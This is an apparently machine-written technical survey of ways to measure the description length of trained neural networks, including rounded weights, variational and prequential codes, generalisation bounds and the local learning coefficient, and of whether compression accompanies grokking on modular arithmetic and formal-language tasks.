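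Disorganisation should matter when a network has to change. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares Picbreeder's well-organised networks with conventionally trained ones and argues that Picbreeder's are better at keeping old skills while learning new ones.

### Tests on larger models

The small networks in these experiments were trained on only one kind of data. A large model trained on most of what people have written might do better, because its data describe maps, board games and Newton's laws in many forms. Vafa and colleagues also tested some large models in their 2024 study. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 21%.

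In 2025, researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of five planets with ten force values for each, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the missing values along the orbits were poor. These models surely had Newton's law available from their training, so the failure shows only that the prompt did not lead them to apply it.

No one seems to have directly repeated the taxi or orbit study on a current large model. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) reports the closest test from 2026. Zhang asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to work out unfamiliar laws from 10 to 12 observations written in everyday language. The models had to state the rules, make them precise and use them to predict new cases.

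The models passed 6 of 15 trials in a world where force equals mass times velocity, 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in an invented world with laws in four domains. In that last world, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated the wrong amount, because they reverted to the formulas of real physics. Zhang measured how well models find new rules from a few examples, not how compactly they store what they learned in training. Newer models may do better.

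### From a low loss to a short rule

A low loss on new data shows that a model has captured regularities and, when there are too many possible inputs to store, that it isn't just looking up answers in a list. It is much weaker evidence of how many separate rules the model uses. A patchwork of rules is most likely to fail in rare situations, which barely affect average loss, as with the murderer's name in the detective story. If the taxi model's loss were 3 bits higher at the late, distant positions that make up 0.1% of its normal routes, its average loss would rise by only 0.003 bits per turn.

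Good prediction is stronger evidence of a compact model of the source when the data regularly include situations that a patchwork would get wrong. Random walks visit the same intersections by many routes and with many destinations, so a model saves bits by representing where it is. A model can predict shortest routes well with much less information about its location. Two models can therefore score similarly well on their own test data when only one has learned the map. This is a reason to test on detours as well as on more data of the same kind.

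*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that large models can combine compact procedures with memorised facts and rough heuristics. It proposes asking which mechanisms handle a given task, instead of whether the model as a whole understands. A single loss figure averages over all these mechanisms.

Even finding an accurate map inside a network does not show that its model of the city is compact. Listing the start, direction and end of each of Manhattan's 9,846 streets takes about 27 bits per street, or 270,000 bits in total. The random-walk model has 1.5 billion parameters, which take 24 billion bits at 16 bits each, nearly 90,000 times as many. Most of those bits may be redundant, and the model also has to track its position and choose a route. But neither its loss nor the map that Beckmann and colleagues found inside it shows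 how many bits the model needs.

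## Measuring the description length of a trained network

The simplest way to measure a network's description length is to multiply its number of parameters by the number of bits used to store each one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives this as one example of a description length, proportional to b|θ| for |θ| parameters at b bits each. It is a valid upper bound, because anyone who knows the network's architecture and receives all the parameters can run the network. But it is the same before and after training, even though a short program and a random seed are enough to recreate the randomly initialized network.

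The file also records many choices that don't affect the output. Reordering a layer of 1,000 neurons, along with their connections, leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so the file uses about 8,500 bits to record an arbitrary order. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out of it also leaves the output unchanged. Other weights have so little influence that they can be rounded coarsely or deleted.

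### Rounding and coding the weights

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) choose a range from −m to m, move any weight outside it to the nearest end, and round every weight to the closest point on a grid of n evenly spaced values. Each weight then takes log₂ n bits. They make the grid coarser until the loss rises by a fixed amount.

An entropy code can shorten the result by giving common values shorter codewords. For N weights, the length is about

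L = N × Σ f(v) log₂ 1/f(v),

where f(v) is the share of weights that have the value v. Suppose the grid has 16 values, so a plain list takes 4 bits per weight. If 90% of the weights round to zero and the rest are spread evenly over the other 15 values, the entropy code needs only 0.86 bits per weight.

In 2015 Song Han, Huizi Mao and William Dally combined these steps by deleting weak connections, making the remaining weights share a small set of values, and applying an entropy code. This shrank AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, from 240 megabytes to 6.9, or about 0.9 bits per weight, with no loss of accuracy.

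This method misses any regularity that involves several weights at once. A short formula can describe a million weights that follow a cosine wave, but an entropy code that treats each weight separately encodes them as a million scattered values. The result also depends on how much extra loss we accept, and a model can lose a rare ability completely while its average loss rises only slightly. Even at 4 bits per weight, the taxi model trained on random walks would take about 22,000 times as many bits as the list of Manhattan's streets.

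### Charging only for the precision a weight needs

A single grid for the whole network wastes bits on weights that need little precision. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp found a way to recover these bits, known as the bits-back argument. Suppose a weight takes 10 bits on a fine grid, but any of 16 neighbouring values would work equally well. The sender can use four bits of another message to choose which of the 16 to send. Once the receiver has the weights and the data, she can repeat the sender's calculation, find the 16 acceptable values, and read the four bits back from the choice. The weight therefore adds only six bits to the total length.

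The general version replaces each weight with a probability distribution. Sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution α before seeing the data, and training produces a distribution β over weights that work well. The variational code then has the length

L = KL(β‖α) + the average of −log₂ p_θ(D) over weights θ drawn from β,

where D is the data and the KL term charges for the weights as CompressARC charges for its random inputs, with α in place of the standard bell curve.

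For example, let the prior be a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A weight that has to be 0.5 to within about 0.01 takes 6.1 bits to describe. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is good enough, it takes 0.64 bits. A weight that does not matter can keep its prior distribution and takes no bits.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) tested the variational code on images of handwritten digits, once with the true labels and once with random ones. With true labels, the total description length was well below that of a plain list of the labels, and about half of it described the weights. With random labels, the part for the weights fell to zero and the total matched the length of the plain list. An ordinary network with enough parameters can memorise random labels, but doing so did not shorten the description under the variational code.

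The code can still be much longer than necessary. Researchers usually give every weight its own independent bell curve. Independent curves cannot represent cases where two weights can vary as long as their product stays the same. Training may also fail to find the best curves.

The same calculation works for a probe of a model's internal states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures both how well a probe predicts and how many bits it takes to describe the probe. A probe with a long description may be computing much of what researchers would otherwise attribute to the model.

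### Adding up the loss during training

Prequential coding avoids sending the weights at all, because the receiver repeats the sender's training, as tufazip's decompressor does. Both start with the same untrained network, training procedure and random seed. The sender encodes each batch of data using the network's current predictions, and then both train on that batch. The total is

L_preq = −Σ log₂ p(x_t | x before t).

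At the end, the receiver has all the data and an identical trained network.

Suppose two networks learn the modulo-113 table from four batches of 1,000 entries. The receiver already has the pairs of numbers, so the sender encodes only the answers. Each row of the loss table gives the loss on a batch before the network trains on it.

| Batch | Network A, loss per answer | Network A, total | Network B, loss per answer | Network B, total |
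|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.82 bits | 6,820 bits | 6.82 bits | 6,820 bits |
| 2 | 6.00 bits | 6,000 bits | 0.50 bits | 500 bits |
| 3 | 2.00 bits | 2,000 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 0.10 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| All | | 14,920 bits | | 7,320 bits |

These totals cover both the data and the network. To estimate the network's share, researchers subtract the number of bits the final network would need for the same data:

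L(model) ≈ L_preq − L_final.

Both final networks have learned the rule and need almost no bits to encode the data, so the estimates are 14,920 and 7,320 bits. On a graph of loss against the amount of data, the estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) concludes that a simple model, in this sense, is one that a network learns quickly.

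A network that learns quickly gets a short description length under this estimate, but its rules may not be short. The two networks give the same answers, yet one has twice the description length of the other, and both are far longer than the 296-bit one-line program. Network B may have learned faster only because its designers placed the input numbers around a circle in advance. The estimate does not depend directly on the number of weights or their precision, but it depends heavily on the layout and training procedure, which count as shared knowledge and add almost nothing to the total.

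Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, who use this estimate to measure epiplexity, point out that it isn't a strict upper limit on the network's length. Each of the two code lengths is an upper limit, but the difference between two upper limits need not be one. They therefore also use a stricter method, requential coding, in which a student network learns from text that a teacher network generates. The exact text does not matter as long as it is typical of the teacher, so the sender pays only for the difference between the teacher's predictions and the student's. The student's length is approximately

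L(model) ≈ Σ KL(teacher‖student),

added up over the training steps. If both networks expect heads and tails equally often, for instance, the next coin toss adds nothing to this sum. A small overhead for each step usually makes little difference. The prequential estimate is typically several times longer, though the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order. Requential coding takes two to ten times as long to run.

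In 2026, Yang and colleagues gave the subtraction a firmer basis by proving that, on average, its result is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights under a particular code. That code gives short codewords to networks that the same training procedure would often produce if the same inputs had other possible labels. The theorem requires a network that fits its training labels well but has not memorised them so strongly that the labels can be recovered exactly from its weights.

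They then trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training loss and test loss, compared with 0.25 for an earlier measure of the information in the weights. The estimate also worked well for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, except that it was negative for three that had barely learned their task. The study did not include language models.

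What we subtract makes a large difference when a network has memorised its data. Suppose it trains on 1,000 random labels from ten classes and treats all ten as equally likely for any image it has not seen. The prequential total is about 3,320 bits. If the network ends up memorising every label, its final training loss is zero and the estimate is 3,320 bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss on new test data instead:

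EDL = L_preq − n × (test loss per example),

where n is the number of training examples. The network still needs 3.32 bits for each new label, so its excess description length (EDL) is zero. The first estimate includes what the network has stored, and the second includes only what helps with new cases.

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for fine-tuning, to help distinguish teaching a model something new from bringing out an ability it already had. A model may need only a few examples to show an ability that would take many bits to teach from scratch. A low EDL therefore means that fine-tuning added little, though the model may already have contained a great deal.

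### How far the codes differ

Blier and Ollivier compared several codes on two image data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). The task was to send the labels to someone who already had the images. The codes used different networks. The figures for stored weights are lower limits because they leave out the bits for the labels.

| Code | MNIST, 60,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 50,000 labels |
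|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8.6 million bits | over 428 million bits |
| Compressed weights | over 400,000 bits | over 14 million bits |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 9,280 bits | over 92,800 bits |
| Variational code | about 22,000 bits | 89,000 bits |
| Prequential code | 4,100 bits | 45,300 bits |

In the random subspace method, training can change the weights only along a limited number of randomly chosen directions. A network needed 290 directions to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, and storing one 32-bit number for each direction takes 9,280 bits. Researchers also call the number of directions needed an intrinsic dimension, but it describes the space of weights rather than the model's internal states.

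The prequential code took about 0.07 bits per digit label, and the final network classified 99.5% of new digits correctly. A good image classifier seems to be a much longer description than a list of the answers if we measure its compressed weights, but it compresses those answers very well if we use the prequential code. So a claim that a network does or does not compress its data means little unless we know which code was used to measure it.

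The variational code's poor results surprised Blier and Ollivier because its training directly minimises code length. They could not tell whether the distributions were too simple, the search had failed or the ideal version of the method was inefficient. The prequential code's weakness is that a large network can predict badly when it has seen little data. One of their networks predicted CIFAR-10 labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. Starting with a simpler model and switching later reduces these losses.

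These 2018 experiments used small data sets, but the choice of codes has changed little since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes variational and prequential coding as the two standard methods for neural networks.

### What a short description guarantees

A short description can also guarantee that a model's success isn't just luck. For one model chosen in advance, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on m random examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). At most 2^L models can have descriptions of L bits, so the chance that this happens to any of them is at most 2^L times as large. If we want that chance to be no more than δ, the gap is at most

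ε = √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For example, suppose a model has a description of 10,000 bits and was trained on 100,000 examples. With 99% confidence, its error rate on new examples is at most 19 percentage points higher than on the training examples. If the description takes a million bits, the limit rises to 186 points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

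Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds of this kind for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They trained models to be extremely compressible, the largest with more than 800 million parameters. But they counted each document as one example, and a training set has far fewer documents than a model has parameters, so the models had to be compressed so much that their output was ungrammatical.

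In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead, which gave them many more examples and useful bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The guarantee is weaker because it covers only how well the model would predict new draws of each next token after the same preceding text, not whole new documents or new tasks.

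In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) improved the token bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. They assume about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computing power. At 3 bits per parameter, the model's description then takes 0.15 bits per training token. In their typical example, the training loss is about 2.9 bits per token, and the bound guarantees a loss no more than about 2.6 bits higher. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

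*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* concludes from its bounds that larger models are not simply better at repeating their training data. This is a convincing argument against pure memorisation, because a description of 0.15 bits per token is too short to contain a copy of the text. The argument does not show that the model has only a few rules, since 10 billion parameters at 3 bits each still take 30 billion bits.

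Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues also made prequential estimates for Pythia, a family of public language models. The estimates grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, while the size of the rounded weights grew in direct proportion to the number of parameters. For the models they tested, rounding the weights to 4 bits each gave the shorter description. If the trend continues, the prequential estimate should become shorter at 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the exact point is very uncertain because the fitted exponent could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

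### The volume around a solution

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, counts bits by asking how exactly the weights have to be right. Let w* be a network's trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A large volume means that a rough description of the weights is good enough. Apart from a small correction, each halving of the permitted loss adds λ bits to the description.

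Consider a network with two weights. If an error in either weight raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error, λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect, λ is 1/2. Making the permitted loss 16 times smaller adds four bits in the first case and two in the second. When all d weights of a network matter in this way, λ is d/2. In neural networks it is usually smaller, because the weights can change in many directions without changing the output.

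Urdshals and colleagues connected the LLC to MDL in 2025. They proved that, if the model family contains the true distribution, there is a two-part code that needs about

λ log₂ n − (m − 1) log₂ log₂ n

bits more than the true distribution would to encode n examples. Each doubling of the data therefore adds about λ bits. The code gives shorter codewords to distributions that fill more of the network's weight space. It treats as simple whatever the network's layout makes easy to express, so the layout plays the part of a reference machine.

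According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a smooth change of coordinates does not change the LLC. For instance, storing the logarithm of every positive weight would change how many bits a rounding grid needs, but not the LLC. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, says that the LLC can reveal differences in complexity between models with similar training losses.

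For a large network, nobody can calculate λ exactly. Researchers estimate it by repeatedly disturbing the weights, while keeping them near w*, and measuring the average rise in loss:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at w*),

where n is the number of examples and β controls how far the weights can wander into regions of higher loss. In theory β should not matter much, but in practice the estimates depend on it. One estimate for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters took about three and a half hours on a powerful graphics processor.

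To check such estimates, Urdshals and colleagues compared them with the rounding method at different points in the training of Pythia models. Over much of the training, a straight line relating the two measures accounted for at least 98% of the variation. This agreement is encouraging because the methods are so different, but both measures rise during training and the fits leave out some points, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The permitted rise in loss was also large, at 0.5 nats. By comparison, loss on OpenAI's own code fell by only about 0.15 between GPT-4 and the OpenAI model that produces new mathematics. The comparison is rough because the test data differ, but a network whose loss has risen by 0.5 has probably lost many of its abilities.

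### Training a network to be short

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, asked whether training could minimise description length directly. Their ideal objective is

min over f of K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f),

where f is the function the network computes, X the inputs and Y the correct outputs. They proved that transformers can approach this ideal, up to a constant, as they get more layers and room for longer inputs. The proof makes a transformer imitate a universal computer, with a program stored in extra tokens at the start of the input. The prior then gives each program a codeword about as long as the program. The guarantee depends on the reference machine and holds only for the best possible weights.

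A practical version uses a variational code whose prior has several peaks. Weights that cluster around a few common values take few bits to encode, much like weights on a coarse grid. The test task was parity, which is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. The network was trained on short strings and tested on longer ones.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
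|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Written by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers used a compiler that turns a program into a transformer to produce the last set of weights. This solution was more than 3,000 times shorter by the chosen measure, so the objective clearly favoured it, but training from random weights never reached it. In a simpler experiment, the peaks of the prior merged into one during training, which removed the reward for clustering. The same may have happened with parity.

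The experiment is good evidence that the shorter solution generalises better on this task. It also shows that a measured length can be far greater than necessary. If Shaw and colleagues had not known the answer, they would have had only the measurement of 2.8 million bits and no way to tell that 870 were enough.

Their ideal objective also has a limitation that better training could not remove. K(f) depends only on what the network does, so it can be small even if the network has memorised every answer, as with Block's table of conversations.

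### Mechanisms, features and proofs

Measuring the mechanism itself requires dividing the network into parts that do recognisable jobs. Dan Braun and colleagues proposed one way in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which they call attribution-based parameter decomposition. It looks for components P₁, P₂, …, each as large as the full set of weights θ*, that add up to the original network:

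θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Braun and colleagues define a network's mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the description length of the network's behaviour per data point. For each input, their method estimates how much each component contributed to the output. It then trains the components so that a few simple ones can reproduce the network's output on any one input.

In small networks designed with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms. It needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, so Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey followed it with stochastic parameter decomposition later in 2025. This newer method uses simpler components and tests their importance by removing random amounts of the ones that seem unnecessary. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs then applied it to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They found components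 for concepts such as golf and basketball, but were still far from describing the entire model.

A network can have a short description per data point and still have a long description overall. Suppose a network has memorised the modulo-113 table, with one component for each entry. Each answer uses a single component, which takes about 20 bits to describe, 13.6 to identify it and 6.8 for its contents. A network that uses the rule needs all 296 bits of the rule for every answer. The memorising network therefore looks simpler by this measure, although its total description is far longer. The measure is useful for choosing between ways of dividing up one network, but not for determining which of two networks is more compact.

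A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that divides up a model's internal states instead of its weights. It learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers usually want few active features and a small error. These aims alone favour enormous dictionaries, and in the extreme case every state gets its own entry.

Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey (2024) proposed judging the dictionaries by MDL. Describing a state requires naming each active feature, giving its strength and correcting the remaining error. With 60 active features from a dictionary of 25,000, and 8 bits for each strength, the names and strengths take about 1,360 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds a bit to each name, so the larger dictionary must save at least 60 bits elsewhere to be worthwhile, before counting its own length. On images of handwritten digits,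 line segments were the best features under this test, while whole memorised digits and tiny fragments did worse. The method measures how efficiently the features describe a model's states, but a short description need not explain how the model calculates those states.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs instead. They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, then proved lower limits on their accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the amount of computation needed to check it. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, one proof consists of running the network on all 16.8 million possible lists. A shorter one relies on an explanation of the weights to cover many lists at once.

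"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on accuracy across 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of similar length. The main obstacle was that the weights contained many small errors with no apparent pattern. In practice such errors may largely cancel out, but a short proof has to allow for them all adding up. A network can therefore follow a simple algorithm closely without having a short proof that it does.

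All three methods measure descriptions that researchers have found, which can be shorter or longer than the network's own algorithm. For example, "it adds modulo 113" completely describes what a network does, even if the network has stored every answer separately. Researchers may also need pages of special cases to describe a network because they have missed the rule it uses. An explanation gives an upper limit on the length of the network's algorithm only if it follows the network's steps and is complete enough for someone to repeat them.

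### What each number includes

| Measure | What it includes | What it depends on | Largest model in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters × bits | Every stored weight, useful or not | Layout and precision | Any size |
| Rounded and coded weights | Weights to the precision needed for a chosen loss | Layout, grid and permitted loss | 70 billion parameters, in the token bounds |
| Variational code | Weights to the precision needed, and the data | Layout, prior and success of training | Small image networks and transformers |
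| Prequential estimate | What the network learned during training | Layout, training procedure and data, but not storage precision | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Local learning coefficient | How fast the bits grow as the permitted loss shrinks | Layout and data; estimates also depend on sampling settings | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Parameter decomposition | Components used for each input | Layout and method of decomposition | 124 million parameters |
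| Sparse autoencoder judged by MDL | Features, their strengths and the remaining error | Dictionary and precision of the strengths | Main test used images rather than a model's states |
| Compact proof | Computation needed to check a guarantee | Layout, explanation and strength of the guarantee | Small transformers |

Only some of these numbers are lengths in bits, and even those count different things. If we compared a prequential estimate for one network with the compressed file size of another, the difference would mostly reflect the methods. It is much safer to compare the same network at different points in training, with the same code and the same permitted loss, because most of the arbitrary choices then stay fixed.

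## Whether description length falls when a network finds a rule

If a network replaces stored answers with a rule, its description length should fall. The best-studied comparison of a network at different points in its training comes from grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only later handles unseen ones correctly. Addition modulo 113 is the clearest test case, because researchers have worked out how a trained network computes it.

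### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the modulo-113 addition table, about 3,830 sums. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

The finished network adds by rotating. Imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. To add 55 and 71, turn the pointer 55 marks from zero and then another 71. It passes zero once and stops at 13, which is the right answer, so there is no separate step for subtracting 113. The network represents each position by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines two angles x and y with the standard formulas

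cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

It then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring marks. The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct.

On this dial, 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13. The network therefore uses five dials, which make 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns in 113 steps, and adds their scores. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

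Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them, cutting the loss by 70%. Throughout training, they also measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. From these measurements they identified three phases of training.

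| Phase | Passes through the data | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network learns the training sums without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | It relies increasingly on rotation for the training sums, but still fails on unseen ones |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrink sharply, the memorised answers fade and the network gets unseen sums right |

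The rotation mechanism was therefore in place well before the test scores improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised answers, which spoiled the general algorithm's results until cleanup removed it.

The memorised answers take about 26,000 bits as a plain list, and the rule takes a few hundred. A network that stores both should therefore have a slightly longer description than one that stores only the answers, even though it has learned more. Its description should become much shorter only when it discards the answers.

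### Compressing the network as it learns

The raw size of the network stays at about 7.3 million bits throughout training, so we can't use it to detect any of this. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) therefore removed as much irrelevant detail as they could before measuring. They trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113 and compressed them at many points during training.

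The method simplifies each table of weights by keeping only its strongest directions. Keeping ten directions of a 512 by 128 table, for example, reduces 65,536 numbers to about 6,400. The method then rounds the numbers and compresses them with the ordinary file compressor bzip2. An automatic search tries different amounts of simplification and rounding, and keeps the smallest file whose weights change the training loss by less than a set amount, usually 1.

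For all four operations, when networks were trained with regularisation (any added pressure towards simpler weights), their compressed size rose while they memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, the networks memorised the training sums but never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high.

The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from bzip2 alone, and the pattern depends on this extra compression. With bzip2 alone, the size hardly changed during training. With rounding but no simplification, the files were about twice as large as with the full method, and the rise and fall was no longer clear for addition and subtraction under the most common kind of regularisation. Changing the permitted loss did not remove the pattern. However, a change of 1 is large, because a network with a loss of 1, in the usual units, typically gives the right answer a probability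 of only about 37%.

Even the smallest files were much longer than the rule. By the bound in the previous section, a 296-bit rule that fitted the 2,554 training sums for addition would have an error rate of at most about 20% on new sums, with 99% confidence. None of the compressed networks was short enough for the bound to guarantee anything. The method can detect that a network has become simpler, but it can't measure how simple the network is.

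### Cause, consequence or weight decay

DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. Their curves can't establish this, because regularisation might cause both the shorter description and the better test results. Weight decay, the most common kind of regularisation, pulls every weight towards zero during training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The generalising circuit gets the same results with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

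There is also a theoretical reason to expect weight decay to compress. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that the smallest weight norm (the overall size of the weights) a network needs to compute a complex enough function is roughly proportional to L / log L, where L is the length of the shortest program for that function. This applies to the network with the smallest possible norm, which training may not find.

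In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), whether networks grokked addition modulo 97 depended on the strength of weight decay. At strengths of 0.01 or less, none of the ten networks did. Between 0.1 and 1, all ten did, and the average time fell from 12,700 steps to 2,100 as the strength increased. At 2, only three succeeded, and at 5, none did.

Weight decay isn't always necessary for grokking, though. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without it, while the weight norm kept rising. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that the norm controls the delay, but also cites an experiment by Golechha in which networks grokked handwritten digits and film reviews with no weight decay and a growing norm. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), penalties that favour zero weights or low-rank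 weight matrices also led to grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model mathematically and shows that the delay can occur without weight decay, although regularisation affects how accurate the model can become.

These results are evidence against a shrinking weight norm as the cause of grokking, but weaker evidence against a shrinking description length. Doubling every weight doubles the norm, but the weights remain just as compressible if we also double the spacing of the rounding grid.

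*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) explains grokking by the size of each training update relative to the weights, without appealing to simplicity. On this account, weight decay helps because the same update changes a network more when its weights are small. Raising the learning rate has a similar effect, and the experimenters could use it to trigger grokking when they chose.

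The order of events also matters, since compression can't cause generalisation that came before it. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) found that compression began after test accuracy had started to rise in all 45 runs with one type of network and in 28 of 29 with another. Forcing the weight tables to have few directions did not speed up grokking. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports the opposite order, with the network's internal representations becoming concentrated in fewer directions before it generalised. Both papers could be right, since they measure different things.

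*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) tested weight decay by switching it off after a network had grokked a task with brackets. The network kept its accuracy, so it did not need continued compression to keep the rule. But it had already found the rule, so the test can't show whether weight decay helped the network find it.

Most likely, the network forms the rule while it still holds its memorised answers, and much of the fall in description length comes later, as those answers disappear. If so, a falling description length is a sign that the network no longer depends on stored answers, and probably not the reason it found the rule.

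### Training for a short description

A more direct test of whether compression can produce a rule is to train networks to minimise description length. Lan, Geyer and colleagues did this in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward. Training minimised L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to list the network's units, connections and weights.

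Lan and colleagues encode each weight as a fraction. The weight 1/10 takes 13 bits, while the smaller weight 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57. Because this length jumps as a weight changes, gradient descent can't minimise it. They used a genetic algorithm, which made random changes to a population of 125,000 networks and kept those with shorter total description lengths.

In one task, each string was a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The search used 500 of these strings, with at most 22 a's each, and produced a network with a single hidden unit that counts up for each a and down for each b. The network is so small that Lan and colleagues could prove it works for strings of any length. They also trained standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations, some with the usual penalties on large weights. The best of these predicted 99.8% of the predictable symbols in longer strings.

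The search failed on strings with two kinds of nested brackets. It settled on a network with a total of 148,497 bits, while a correct network that the researchers had built by hand had a total of 147,804 bits. The correct network therefore scored better on the objective, but the search did not find it.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked whether a correct network would score better than an incorrect one on ordinary training objectives. They built a correct network by hand for the task with a's and b's, using the LSTM, a common recurrent design. They then trained networks of the same design in 3,360 configurations. The best of these trained on strings with at most 21 a's. It worked on strings with up to 72 a's but failed at 73.

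| Lowest score found near each network | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Loss plus a penalty on the size of weights (L1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| Loss plus a penalty on squared weights (L2) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The standard penalties favour the flawed network by a wide margin. The hand-built network has weights of 127, which make its internal switches turn fully on or off. The number 127 takes only 19 bits in this code, but a penalty on squared weights counts it as 16,129. The two networks predict the training strings about equally well, so even a much weaker penalty would favour the flawed one. Lan and colleagues could examine only the neighbourhoods of these two networks, so a network elsewhere may score better than both under the standard penalties.

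Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six artificial languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started the genetic algorithm from a correct network and ran it under different objectives. The table gives the length of each network it selected and how far its test loss was above the best possible.

| Language | Hand-built network | Description length | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | No penalty |
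|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a's and b's | 139 bits | 139 bits, 0.1% | 460 bits, 0.2% | 600 bits, 11.4% | 430 bits, 13.0% |
| Two kinds of brackets | 579 bits | 327 bits, 2.0% | 1,629 bits, 16.1% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% | 1,757 bits, 12.5% |
| A fragment of English | 870 bits | 414 bits, 2.0% | 1,215 bits, 12.6% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% | 2,625 bits, 39.4% |

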